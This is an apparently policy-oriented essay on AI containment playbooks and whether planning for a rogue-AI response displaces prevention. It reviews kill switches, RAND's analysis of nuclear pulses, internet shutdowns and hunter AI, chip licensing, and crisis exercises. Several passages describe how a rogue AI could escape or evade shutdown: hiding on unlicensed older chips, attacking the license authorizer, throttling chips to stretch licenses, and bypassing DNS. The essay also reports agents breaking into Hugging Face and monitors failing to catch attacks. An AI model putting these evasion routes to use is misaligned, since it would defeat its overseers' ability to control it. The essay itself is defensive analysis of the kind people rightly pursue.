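Gruetzemacher says that discussion of AI safety has concentrated almost entirely on prevention and alignment. If so, work on response could grow a great deal without taking much away from prevention. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people work on prevention, that 30 of them move to planning, and that each 1% loss of prevention staff makes a catastrophe 1% more likely. The move makes a catastrophe 3% more likely, so the plan is worth it only if it averts more than about 3% of catastrophes. Prevention would probably lose fewer people than this, because many of the people needed for planning, such as experts on power grids and food supply, don't work on alignment.

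Political attention is scarcer. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that a compulsory kill switch has support from both US parties and some of the industry. The article counts a ban on superintelligence and a pause in development among the "most heavy-handed" Democratic proposals. Critics have reason to worry that the measure that restricts companies less has wider support. But this doesn't show that the kill switch drew support away from a ban or a pause. Either might have had no better chance if nobody had mentioned a kill switch, and Congress hadn't passed the kill switch either.

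Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, describes some companies as trying to contain AI "rather than slow its development". Containment there means restricting which files, tools and websites a model can reach, which is a form of prevention. But the companies keep building more capable models, and a government could likewise treat a containment playbook as a substitute for slowing development.

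Gruetzemacher argues for resilience measures, including emergency food supplies and physical shutdown controls, and calls them "politically tractable and immediately actionable". Gruetzemacher contrasts them with slowing AI, which is politically contentious, and with solving alignment, which is technically uncertain. A minister who would rather not confront the AI companies could easily take this argument as permission to stockpile food instead.

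Gruetzemacher's framework treats resilience as a way to reduce risk in addition to prevention. The argument from neglect is sensible, because if nearly everyone works on prevention, the first few people to work on resilience may achieve more than a few extra alignment researchers would. But the argument holds only while resilience remains neglected, and it gives no reason to spend less on prevention.

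The claim that resilience is tractable also looks too strong. Gruetzemacher wants experts to compile an exhaustive list of the conditions under which people could still regain control, then engineer each of them securely. This would take significant resources, and Gruetzemacher isn't sure which organizations could manage it. Regulating dual-use technologies, such as bioengineering equipment, would meet more political resistance, and many of the measures would have limited effect unless most of the world adopted them. Although resilience is easy to start, finishing it could be about as hard politically as some of the limits on AI development that it is supposed to avoid. A government that chose resilience because it was easier might end up with neither resilience nor limits on AI development.

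### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls many plans for nuclear war, reactor accidents and huge oil spills "fantasy documents", meaning they have no chance of working but serve as symbols of control and order. For example, the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war set out who would replace staff who died, and members of Congress asked who would still be able to write letters.

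Clarke's idea came from a disaster in Alaska. Alyeska, a company that represented the seven oil firms behind the Alaska pipeline, was mainly responsible for the first response to any spill in Prince William Sound. Its plan ran to 248 pages, perhaps two-thirds of them maps and lists of equipment. State regulators insisted that it include a spill of 200,000 barrels, so Alyeska added about two pages of detail and called such a spill "highly unlikely". According to *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989), the scenario assumed good visibility, low waves, flawless communication and full cooperation among the agencies. It also assumed lighter winds than the plan's other scenario, which covered a spill one-fiftieth the size. In the scenario, crews would recover half of the oil at sea, and only 5% would remain in the environment.

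On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. Regulators had approved the spill response plan, but workers had unloaded the floating barriers, or booms, from Alyeska's only response barge, and reloading them delayed it by 10 hours. Responders needed nearly 500,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, and had only 4,000. By the third day, winds of 70 miles an hour had made the work too dangerous. Because the water was calm for the first two days, some people argued that the strategy was sound but badly carried out. Clarke disagreed, because so little dispersant was available and the slick was probably too large for any amount of boom to contain.

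In 2010, after another huge spill, this one in the Gulf of Mexico, Clarke explained in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (University of Chicago Press) how the Alaskan planners had arrived at their figures. He says they took assumptions from small spills in fairly sheltered water, where a cleanup can succeed, and applied them with little change to a large one.

AI planners borrow in a similar way from computer security and national emergency systems. This is reasonable for a weak rogue AI, which may behave much like an ordinary computer worm. But officials would be writing a fantasy document if they assumed that the same steps would stop a capable AI that resisted them, or that every government would answer a call and believe the warning. Unlike Alyeska, Gruetzemacher at least lists what the framework leaves out.

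Clarke's cases show that organizations write unworkable plans and that regulators accept them. The cases are weaker evidence that such plans make disasters more likely. In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) complains that Clarke wavers between saying that fantasy documents change nothing and saying that they make organizations less vigilant. Guillén suspects that they do reduce vigilance, and adds that prevention can suffer when staff believe in the plan, but says the book needed a better-supported answer. Clarke also describes several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm.

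In a study of the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island, Clarke and Perrow argue that organizations use plans to justify increasingly complex systems to themselves and others. The equivalent for AI would be a government that cited its containment plan as a reason to allow a more dangerous model.

Shoreham also supports the opposite conclusion, that requiring a plan can strengthen prevention. Federal rules required a workable emergency plan, but the county and the state decided that nobody could safely evacuate the area and refused to take part. The demand for a believable plan had become a way to stop the project, and the finished plant never operated commercially. Regulators could apply the same rule to AI by forbidding a company to train a model until it had shown how it would contain that model. A plan's effect on prevention may therefore depend largely on whether anyone has the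 power to reject a bad one.

### Critics of the kill switch

The critics discussed here mostly attack the idea of a kill switch, and only some of what they say applies to an international plan.

People who want AI development halted can make the objection in its simplest form. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. If MIRI is right, *q* is practically zero for superintelligence, the case that matters most, so a plan to contain it would do net harm if it made anyone even slightly more willing to build it. This argument doesn't rule out plans for weaker systems, although those could still do harm if people assumed they covered superintelligence.

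Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that AI involves such a complex web of technologies that it is "reductive" to boil the problem down to a single kill switch. Baker said the same about a slowdown, so the remark does little to favor prevention over response. It is a fair criticism of politicians who talk as if a switch existed. The criticism applies less to a serious playbook, which would combine many measures, but such a playbook would still have to answer the questions that kill-switch proposals leave open. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, note that it remains unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

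Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, thinks the debate can mislead people into believing that the greatest danger is an AI with a will of its own. In the AFP report that RTL Today published, he says the more concrete risk is growing dependence on AI. This is a good warning about emphasis, since a government that practised only for a hostile AI could neglect hospitals that no longer know how to work without AI. But dependence also makes a shutdown more disruptive, so a good plan would have to deal with it. Preparing hospitals and power companies to work without AI for a week would help with both dependence and containment.

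Bill Gates says a kill switch is "not enough", though he doesn't oppose one. Slashdot's *Bill Gates Says an AI 'Kill Switch' Isn't Enough* (2026) quotes him as saying that the urgent danger is people who use AI for cyberattacks or bioterrorism, and that AI systems do not yet seize computers on their own and resist shutdown. The claim about seizing computers already looked doubtful in late September, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. Gates wants legislation requiring companies to monitor their most sophisticated models and keep records of their use. Few supporters of a containment playbook would disagree, since they need monitoring too.

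### Work that serves both purposes

Planners reply that response and prevention need many of the same tools. Monitoring is the clearest case. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be acting dangerously. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). Such a monitor can prevent an escape if it catches the agent in time, and its alert can start the response if the agent is already out. Baker and the legal scholar Eran Kahana both told Hall that better monitoring is key to catching incidents early.

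Authorization chips like the ones Nitzberg suggested could also help with both prevention and containment. A government could withhold authorization to prevent a dangerous training run, or withdraw it to cut off an escaped AI's computing power. Scribner describes a similar proposal that CNAS made in 2024. Security against theft also serves both purposes, because it makes it harder for an outsider to steal a model's weights and for the model to copy them out.

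The overlap is smaller for the international parts of a playbook. Hotlines, emergency food stocks and agreements on simultaneous shutdowns do little to stop an AI from escaping. The reply is therefore strongest for preparations inside the developer's own systems, which the developer should be making anyway, and weakest for those that only governments can make.

Planners can also use tests and exercises to show that a plan doesn't work, which is probably the best defense against fantasy documents. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks that it had designed. Scribner reports that in ten trials, the monitoring never caught 20 of them and reliably caught only eight. The evaluator METR then spent three weeks attacking the company's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. These results make it hard to believe that monitoring alone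 would stop a determined AI. By contrast, MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" and says its kill order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

Exercises offer less protection against false assurance if the people who wrote the plan also write the scenario. An organization can rehearse easy scenarios every year and become more confident each time. Outsiders should be able to choose the scenario, include in it countries that refuse to cooperate, and publish at least the main failures.

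Some planners also conclude from their own work that prevention matters most. Vermeer's study for RAND found none of the global emergency options reliable, which is a strong argument for prevention, and most of the playbook by Stix and colleagues concerns prevention. People who try to write a realistic plan may well end up less reassured than when they started, but there is a danger that politicians will hear only that a plan exists.

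### Evidence of displacement

President Trump has already offered the kind of assurance that critics fear. Scribner quotes him as saying, about robots, that people will "always have something to stop them". But no international containment plan existed when he said this, so leaders can evidently believe in a remedy without such a plan. A plan that openly described its own weaknesses might even correct that belief.

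Talk of a remedy doesn't seem to have calmed the American public either. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll, taken after Congress had begun to discuss kill switches, in which six in ten adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. But the poll also followed a summer of incidents, which may have raised support for a pause more than any talk of a remedy reduced it.

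The best evidence about companies comes from Anthropic. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. He presented this as a step beyond investing in prevention. About two days later, Jack Clark, also of Anthropic, suggested compulsory kill switches, so support for both a slowdown and a remedy came from one company.

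Anthropic then acted on the first idea. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance AI capabilities to alignment projects. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the main purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident prompted the delay. He considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

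The delay came less than two months after Curi reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the aftermath of an AI disaster. This is at most suggestive evidence that contingency planning does not always displace prevention. It concerns one company, whose leaders have long said that they worry about AI risk, and the planning was mainly about political fallout rather than containment. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the company would have waited longer without the planning.

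Prevention also seems weak across the industry. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing" at the companies. But Adler didn't blame planning for this, and competition explains it at least as well as planning does.

Neither side seems to have firmer evidence. Since governments have no joint containment plan, nobody can compare how they behaved before and after adopting one. Even if they adopted one, its effect might be impossible to measure, because nobody can observe a 5% rise in the probability of something that has never happened. Researchers could more usefully track safety budgets, staff numbers and the time companies spend testing each model. Governments could make any new plan conditional on none of these falling.

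## Whether the available measures would work, and what they would cost

False assurance is more dangerous when containment measures work badly. Vermeer's RAND paper of November 2025 assesses some of the most drastic measures, which the United States might use unilaterally against a rogue AI spreading around the world. Such an AI might be able to keep itself running without human maintenance.

The paper examines three measures: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools that fight the rogue AI. It rules out missile strikes and high-powered microwaves early because they would be hard to use on a global scale. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as splitting up networks or cutting the power to data centers.

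### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which causes sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. The pulse would be meant to destroy the electronics the AI runs on. At its strongest, its field is about 50,000 volts per meter. That would put 500 volts across a one-centimeter antenna, possibly enough to ruin small components attached to it.

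Vermeer identifies four assumptions that would all have to be true. The first is that the pulse would damage the right machines. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, so the same antenna inside would receive about 50 volts. Concrete and masonry give less but still significant protection. Large computing facilities may be fairly well shielded, while power lines are long and exposed, so the pulse might harm the electricity grid more reliably than the computers. Vermeer thinks nobody could find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

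The second assumption is that there would be enough weapons. One explosion could affect over a million square kilometers, but the field would exceed 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometers. A more powerful warhead would hardly help, because the field stops getting stronger above a certain yield. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would also have to be spaced out in time, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one.

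The third assumption is that the pulses would hurt the AI more than they hurt people's ability to fight it. An AI with backups or shielded robots might recover, while people would have crippled the power and communications they needed. Finally, other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating while the United States set off nuclear weapons that damaged their infrastructure. Vermeer warns that even partner countries might not.

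Vermeer concludes that nuclear pulses may not be a viable option. Knowing where the AI was running would greatly reduce the number of explosions needed, but the authorities would then usually do better to cut the power to a group of data centers, or even to a whole region.

### Shutting down the internet

The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to shut it down, all of which are difficult because nobody controls the internet as a whole.

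The first measure would interfere with routing, the process by which about 200,000 networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest providers all stopped routing traffic at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of those providers are probably outside the United States, and there is no published list of them. Monitoring systems would detect the disruption and might automatically reverse it. A very capable AI might also set up its own routes through smaller networks.

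The second would disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations operate the root servers at the top of this system. Nine are headquartered in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this might be the more feasible option. But the operators run nearly 2,000 copies of these servers around the world, and many other servers store the same records. Most lookups would probably keep working for about a day after a shutdown. People would then have great difficulty reaching websites, but an AI could use the numerical addresses. Vermeer calls the system "a solution to a human problem", and shutting it down might hinder the defenders more than the AI.

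The third measure would be to physically disconnect the internet. It has over 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and over 600 active or planned submarine cables. A few sites carry a disproportionate share of the traffic, so disconnecting them would seriously disrupt the internet. But satellites, private cables and direct links between companies would remain. Vermeer considers complete physical disconnection impossible in any useful amount of time.

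Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove its copies, and organize the search without the internet.

Gruetzemacher points out that disrupting an AI doesn't require a complete shutdown, but expects that the AI would probably keep spreading. A partial shutdown would hinder copying more than coordination between copies. The 119-gigabyte model from the Palisade replication tests would take about 16 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second link. If the disruption slowed the link a hundredfold, copying would take about 26 hours. That delay could be very valuable in the first days after an escape. But a short instruction from one copy to another would still arrive almost at once.

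A government can also disconnect its own country much more easily than the whole world. During the protests of January 2011, Egypt's government ordered the country's internet providers to shut down, and most of its connections disappeared within hours and stayed down for about five days. Some Egyptians got around the shutdown by dialing foreign providers by telephone, and a rogue AI might find similar gaps. Still, the episode suggests that the main obstacle to a quick shutdown is that governments don't control other countries' networks, and an agreement between them could remove that obstacle.

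### AI tools sent against the rogue AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of AI tools for use after an escape. "Digital vermin", an idea from Vermeer's RAND colleague Edward Geist, would multiply across computers and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer" AI would track down copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

The hunter and the vermin would both need to break into computers and keep running there. Vermeer thinks it is reasonable to assume that developers could build this ability into a tool, since a rogue AI that had spread widely would presumably have it already. It is much less clear that a hunter could defeat an adaptable opponent while staying under human control. A hunter that had to wait for approval at every step might be too slow, and one that didn't would have the same independence that made the rogue AI dangerous. Safeguards can also create weaknesses.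 People would want a way to turn off the vermin after the crisis, but the rogue AI might discover it and use it first.

An AI built to hunt down the rogue AI could openly use entire data centers, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from scattered machines. Vermeer suggests that this advantage might make up for the restrictions that keep the hunting AI under control. Of the three options, Vermeer considers AI tools relatively more likely to work, though still highly speculative.

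Gruetzemacher would use hunter programs mainly for neutralization, because they can't cut off the AI's power or network immediately. This seems sensible, since a hunter's job would be easier once its target could no longer move. But a government that released one without consent would be breaking into computers in other countries, and their owners might not be able to tell the hunter from the AI it was hunting. Countries would probably need to agree beforehand on its use and on who would be responsible if it damaged the wrong machines.

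Vermeer recommends thinking of the three options as layers. Governments might first send out AI tools to hunt the rogue AI, then shut down the internet to slow its spread, and use nuclear pulses only if everything else had failed. But the layers could interfere with one another. The AI tools need a network to reach their targets, so shutting down the internet would cut them off, and a pulse could destroy the machines they were running on. The combination might therefore work less well than one would expect from looking at each option separately.

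### What Vermeer's conclusions support

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not work against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, but that coordination and planning before a crisis could make better options available. Vermeer also concludes that preventing such a crisis is essential because there may be no effective remedy.

Critics of containment plans can accurately cite the paper's first and third conclusions, and proponents can cite its second, but the paper doesn't directly test the kind of plan they disagree about. It covers global measures that one country would take alone against an extremely dangerous AI, whereas a coordinated playbook would rely mostly on local measures that each government would take on its own territory. The paper therefore isn't evidence that a playbook would fail or that it would succeed. Vermeer says only that coordination "could enable" quick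 local, regional and national responses.

The paper's lists of assumptions give some idea of how much coordination would help. Shutting down routing requires control over nearly all the large providers, the ability to stop their connections quickly, and an AI that can't find another route. Governments acting together could probably meet the first condition, and rehearsals would help with the second, but the third would be as doubtful as before. An agreement could get all twelve root-server operators to cooperate, but it wouldn't stop an AI from using numerical addresses. The obstacles that coordination removes are mostly political, and the technical ones may be enough to defeat the plan if the AI is highly capable.

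Vermeer describes the analysis as preliminary and calls for more research. Gruetzemacher was one of its two peer reviewers and builds on it, so the points they agree on are not entirely independent evidence.

### Cutting power and network links

Local measures look much more promising, at least while the AI is in only a few places. Vermeer told Hall that local interventions could be enough for the incidents seen by September 2026, and that a global cut-off would be "an almost impossible thing to do".

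The authorities would first have to know which machines to turn off. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists what somebody would need to find out before giving the order: where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji note that the organization with technical control may not be the one that developed or owns the system. For example, one company's model might run on a second company's servers in a third company's building. Governments could prepare by keeping an up-to-date register of large data centers, with a contact for each who can act at any hour.

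Data centers have batteries and generators that keep their computers running when the grid fails, so a power cut would also require somebody on site to shut those down. The controls should work by hand in case the AI has taken over the building's software. Gruetzemacher suggests that large power facilities should require two people to authenticate themselves in person before a restart after a shutdown. The same rule would make sense for data centers.

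Disconnecting a building from its networks is less drastic than cutting its power. The computers keep running, so investigators can examine the AI while it is active, and operators can restore normal service sooner. But the AI can keep working inside the building, and it may find a connection that the operators forgot. Disconnection is probably the better first step when the AI seems weak, and a power cut is safer when nobody is sure what the AI can do.

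Both measures can be narrow or broad. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that an operator can disconnect a single chip or an entire data center, and block one address or many. When somebody misuses a company's commercial model, the company may only need to block that person's access. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once, and therefore more coordination.

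A government order can quickly take a centrally hosted model offline, but an order aimed at some users can affect everyone if the company has no way to separate them. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so the order effectively shut down the models worldwide. The case is only a limited precedent for containment, because the company knew where its models were and obeyed the order, and the models weren't trying to escape. It is also much easier to cut off a model's customers than to find every copy of a rogue model that has no customers.

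### Chips that stop without permission

Reaching every building may take too long, and some machines may be in unknown places. Chips that need regular permission to run, like the ones Nitzberg suggested, could stop those machines too. The idea is at least a few years old. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) describes early versions from RAND and CNAS.

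Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, and each circuit would control a simple but essential part of the chip's work. It would operate as follows:

1. The circuit generates a random number and sends it to an authorizer, such as a regulator.
2. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number and sends it back.
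3. The circuit checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the circuit stops working.

A thief would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the parts of the chip around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up only about 0.5% of a large AI chip. The design doesn't depend on sending an "off" signal, which might never reach a hidden chip disconnected from the internet.

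It could also make a power cut more effective. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a government could cut the power to a building, withhold new licenses and then safely restore the power. Lights, cooling and ordinary computers would work again, but the AI chips would not.

It is difficult to choose how long the licenses should last. Petrie suggests days, so that a broken connection to the authorizer doesn't shut down legitimate users. But a chip with a three-day license could keep running a rogue AI for up to three days after the authorizer stopped issuing new ones, which is far too long for a system that doubles every few hours. The AI might extend this further, because the license limits the number of operations rather than the time. A chip running at a tenth of its normal speed could make a three-day license last a month. Nitzberg's suggestion of a message every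 minute would stop the AI much faster, but a two-minute fault at the authorizer could then stop every chip that depended on it.

Most of the system doesn't exist yet. Manufacturers would have to build the circuits into new chips, and somebody would have to set up an authorizer and protect its secret keys. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a faster alternative, a software update that might let existing chips support licensing within a year if they have certain fairly common security features. Petrie warns that such designs could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks.

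Old chips would be a problem for years. Suppose that the world's AI computing power doubles every year, every new chip has the circuits, and owners keep their old chips. After three years, seven-eighths of the total would be under control, but the remaining eighth would equal all the computing power that existed when the rule began. Petrie's main aim is to stop people from secretly using more than 10,000 chips, whereas the largest model in the Palisade tests needed only two. Chip licensing could prevent a rogue AI from taking over large modern data centers, but a smaller rogue AI could survive on older hardware or consumer graphics cards.

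Several governments could share control of the licenses. Petrie mentions systems in which multiple parties must cooperate before a chip can run. If *k* of *n* governments must sign each license, then *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing. With five governments and three required signatures, any three could stop the chips. If all five had to sign, any one could. This would reverse the earlier problem with unanimous consent, because an AI would have to persuade every government to keep signing, rather than persuade one to block the shutdown. Shared control would also prevent a government from secretly keeping its own chips running. But few governments would willingly give their rivals the power to turn off their data centers.

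The politics is difficult even within one country. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". NVIDIA has an obvious interest because it sells the chips, but its opposition would still make the measure harder to introduce. CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* says that another American bill, the Chip Security Act, would require kill switches in chips. This appears to be wrong, since the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a passage saying that nothing in the bill should be read as requiring one.

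### The harm from a shutdown

Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Nicolas Papernot expects shutdowns to do more harm as people come to depend on AI. RTL Today's report mentions businesses, public administration and healthcare, and quotes him calling the costs "enormous".

A software failure in July 2024 gives some idea of what a containment shutdown could be like. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed procedures. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under two hours, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. A containment shutdown would be more deliberate, and officials could try to spare hospitals. But it could last much longer, because they couldn't safely reconnect everything until they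 had dealt with the AI.

Gruetzemacher expects that a digital infrastructure failure lasting several days, even in one region, could severely disrupt supply chains. Losing electricity would be worse, because it would threaten life-support equipment, food and water. An interruption to natural gas could be especially dangerous in cold countries in winter. Gruetzemacher does not estimate how much harm these outages would do, which is a serious gap because the argument for proportionate measures requires some idea of the harm each measure does.

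Let *L* be the loss from an uncontained AI, *C* the harm from a measure, *e* the chance that the measure works, and *g* the probability that the alarm is real. The measure is worth taking if *geL* is greater than *C*, so *g* must be above *C*/(*eL*). The table uses invented numbers, with *L* set at 1,000.

| Measure | Harm it does | Chance that it works | Certainty needed that the alarm is real |
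|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power to one building | 1 | 30% | 0.3% |
| Cutting a country's networks | 200 | 50% | 40% |
| Cutting a country's electricity | 600 | 50% | Over 100%, so never worth it |

With these numbers, officials should cut power to a single building on the slightest serious suspicion, even though that would probably not be enough. Gruetzemacher's rule of proportion, read literally, would also allow a national power cut, since 600 is less than 1,000. But if a measure fails half the time, the harm it prevents when it works must be at least twice the harm it causes. Vermeer's global options do badly by this standard because they would cause great harm and are unlikely to work.

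The formula also supports the main reply to the objection that these measures would do too much harm, which is that governments can reduce the harm beforehand. If emergency supplies and backup systems halved the harm from the national power cut to 300, the power cut would become worthwhile at 60% certainty. Governments may also want such preparations for other reasons. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for making resilience a core part of a competitive national AI strategy. Graduated classes of response also help, because officials can begin with less harmful measures and need strong evidence only for more harmful ones. However, if the AI is spreading quickly, they may not have time to escalate one step at a time.

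Exempting essential services from a shutdown would reduce the harm but leave the AI somewhere to hide. Hospitals, power companies and banks run large numbers of computers, and a capable AI would have good reason to move there first. One compromise would be to let these organizations keep essential machines running without any outside connection. But they would need to design and test such systems years before an incident, and many modern services don't work without the internet.

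### The shutdown system as a target

A system that can turn off a country's AI would attract criminals, hostile governments and the rogue AI itself. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that compulsory kill switches would create new dangers for critical infrastructure without solving the problem they are meant for. It recommends rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead.

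Both opinion pieces attack the AI Kill Switch Act. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). CyberScoop calls the required switch a backdoor, meaning a weakness built in on purpose. It also says the draft exempts incidents during structured testing, which would exclude the kind of incident that prompted the bill.

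The piece's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device from 1993 that gave the US government a way to read users' messages. CyberScoop says that researchers found a flaw in 1994 that let unauthorized people exploit this access. But the flaw that the cryptographer Matt Blaze published that year instead let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. The Clipper Chip is therefore stronger evidence that a kill switch's targets would find a way to disable it, as a rogue AI would try to do, than that outsiders would hijack it.

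The danger depends heavily on the type of switch. A company that hosts its own model can already turn it off, so a law requiring it to keep that ability would add fairly little for an attacker to exploit. A manual switch inside a building is also hard to attack remotely. The risk is much greater when one remote command, or one set of keys, can stop many facilities at once.

This problem is most severe for chip licensing. Petrie notes that someone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licenses and make the switch useless, while someone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, storing the keys in secure hardware, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to use them. These precautions are sensible, but some of them conflict. For example, more backups make the keys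 harder to destroy but give a thief more places to look for them.

Governments could also misuse a shutdown system. CyberScoop asks why foreign governments would want to run American AI agents that somebody in the United States could turn off, and says that Europe is already developing alternatives. The June order probably increased this worry. According to the law scholar Alan Rozenshtein, cited in Small Wars Journal, the United States has enormous power over the most advanced models but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. An international plan could help by specifying who may order a shutdown, on what evidence, and how a country can appeal. Without such limits, countries might avoid the systems that a playbook could most easily control.

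A rogue AI might also use the shutdown system against defenders. If it was running on old chips that didn't need licenses, it could attack the authorizer and stop the newer chips that defenders were using to search for it. Defenders could prepare for this by keeping some computers outside the licensing system and physically guarding them closely. They could also rely more on manual switches, although shutting down many sites would then take longer.

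## What exercises and real incidents show about the speed of response

These measures all depend on someone noticing the AI, working out what it is, and deciding to act in time. Governments have never had to do this together for a rogue AI, so the evidence on how fast they would respond comes from exercises, in which officials and experts talk through an invented crisis, and from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

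### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In 2025, Smith and colleagues at RAND ran the same two-hour exercise four times. Each time, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president in a national security crisis. Current or former top officials filled seven of the 50 places, other current or former government staff filled ten, and analysts filled the rest. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of people with government experience.

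The exercise begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are being reported around the world. The players didn't know who was responsible, and all four groups spent time on that question because their best response depended on the answer. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and tried to preempt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would have needed China's help within days to lock down networks, and the United States could hardly pursue both responses at once.

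While the players were unsure who was responsible for the attack, they looked for measures that would make sense in any case. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Governments could include measures like these in a containment playbook and authorize them in advance. This would let them act without first agreeing on who was behind an attack, which is one of the slowest steps in a response.

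One week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents with no known motive had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories. Every group wanted to strike back but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Every group also wanted to cooperate with other countries, including China, and thought a back channel to Beijing should already exist.

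The players found many other gaps. They had no way to shut down only the most dangerous systems, and they doubted that the government could coordinate a wide shutdown. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first or how much harm the emergency measures would do. Any shutdown would need help from the companies, including foreign ones, that make and run the machines. One group realized it might not be able to trust its own telephones and email.

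These findings support the claim that US officials would have had to improvise in 2025, but they don't show that a plan would have worked. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but the scenario had placed the agents in systems all over the world before the players could act. The designers also made attribution take a week, and nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise couldn't test whether China would have helped. Smith and colleagues suggest that future players could critique ready-made playbooks, or face the same attack with better tools for tracing it, which would come closer to testing a plan.

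### An international shutdown that failed

Players in another exercise, held in Washington, did manage an international shutdown. They used a scenario based on *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which companies race to build superintelligence. According to one participant, the room was full of well-known AI thinkers and current and former officials. The AI went rogue so openly that the players could agree to unplug the servers in every country.

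The players still concluded that they had lost. The shutdown took them a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Most players thought it would eventually outmaneuver everyone else, perhaps by hacking or manipulating people. They had also switched off all the AI systems that might have been able to oppose it.

Critics of planning can point out that these players got more international cooperation than most people expect, and it wasn't enough. Planners can answer that pre-authorization is meant to keep a shutdown from taking months. The exercise can't settle the disagreement, because nobody knows whether a shutdown within a day would have caught every copy of the AI.

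The decision to switch off every AI looks more like a mistake that planning could correct. A playbook could list a few trusted systems for responders to keep running on isolated machines to help with the search. In RAND's exercise, at least some players in every group wanted a plan for continuing to develop defensive AI during an attack. But exemptions would make a joint shutdown harder to verify. A state that wanted to keep its data centers open could say they were running defensive AI, and its rivals would have trouble checking.

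### What exercises can and cannot measure

Exercises are good at exposing missing procedures. If none of the participants knows who can disconnect a power company, that procedure is missing even if the scenario is far-fetched.

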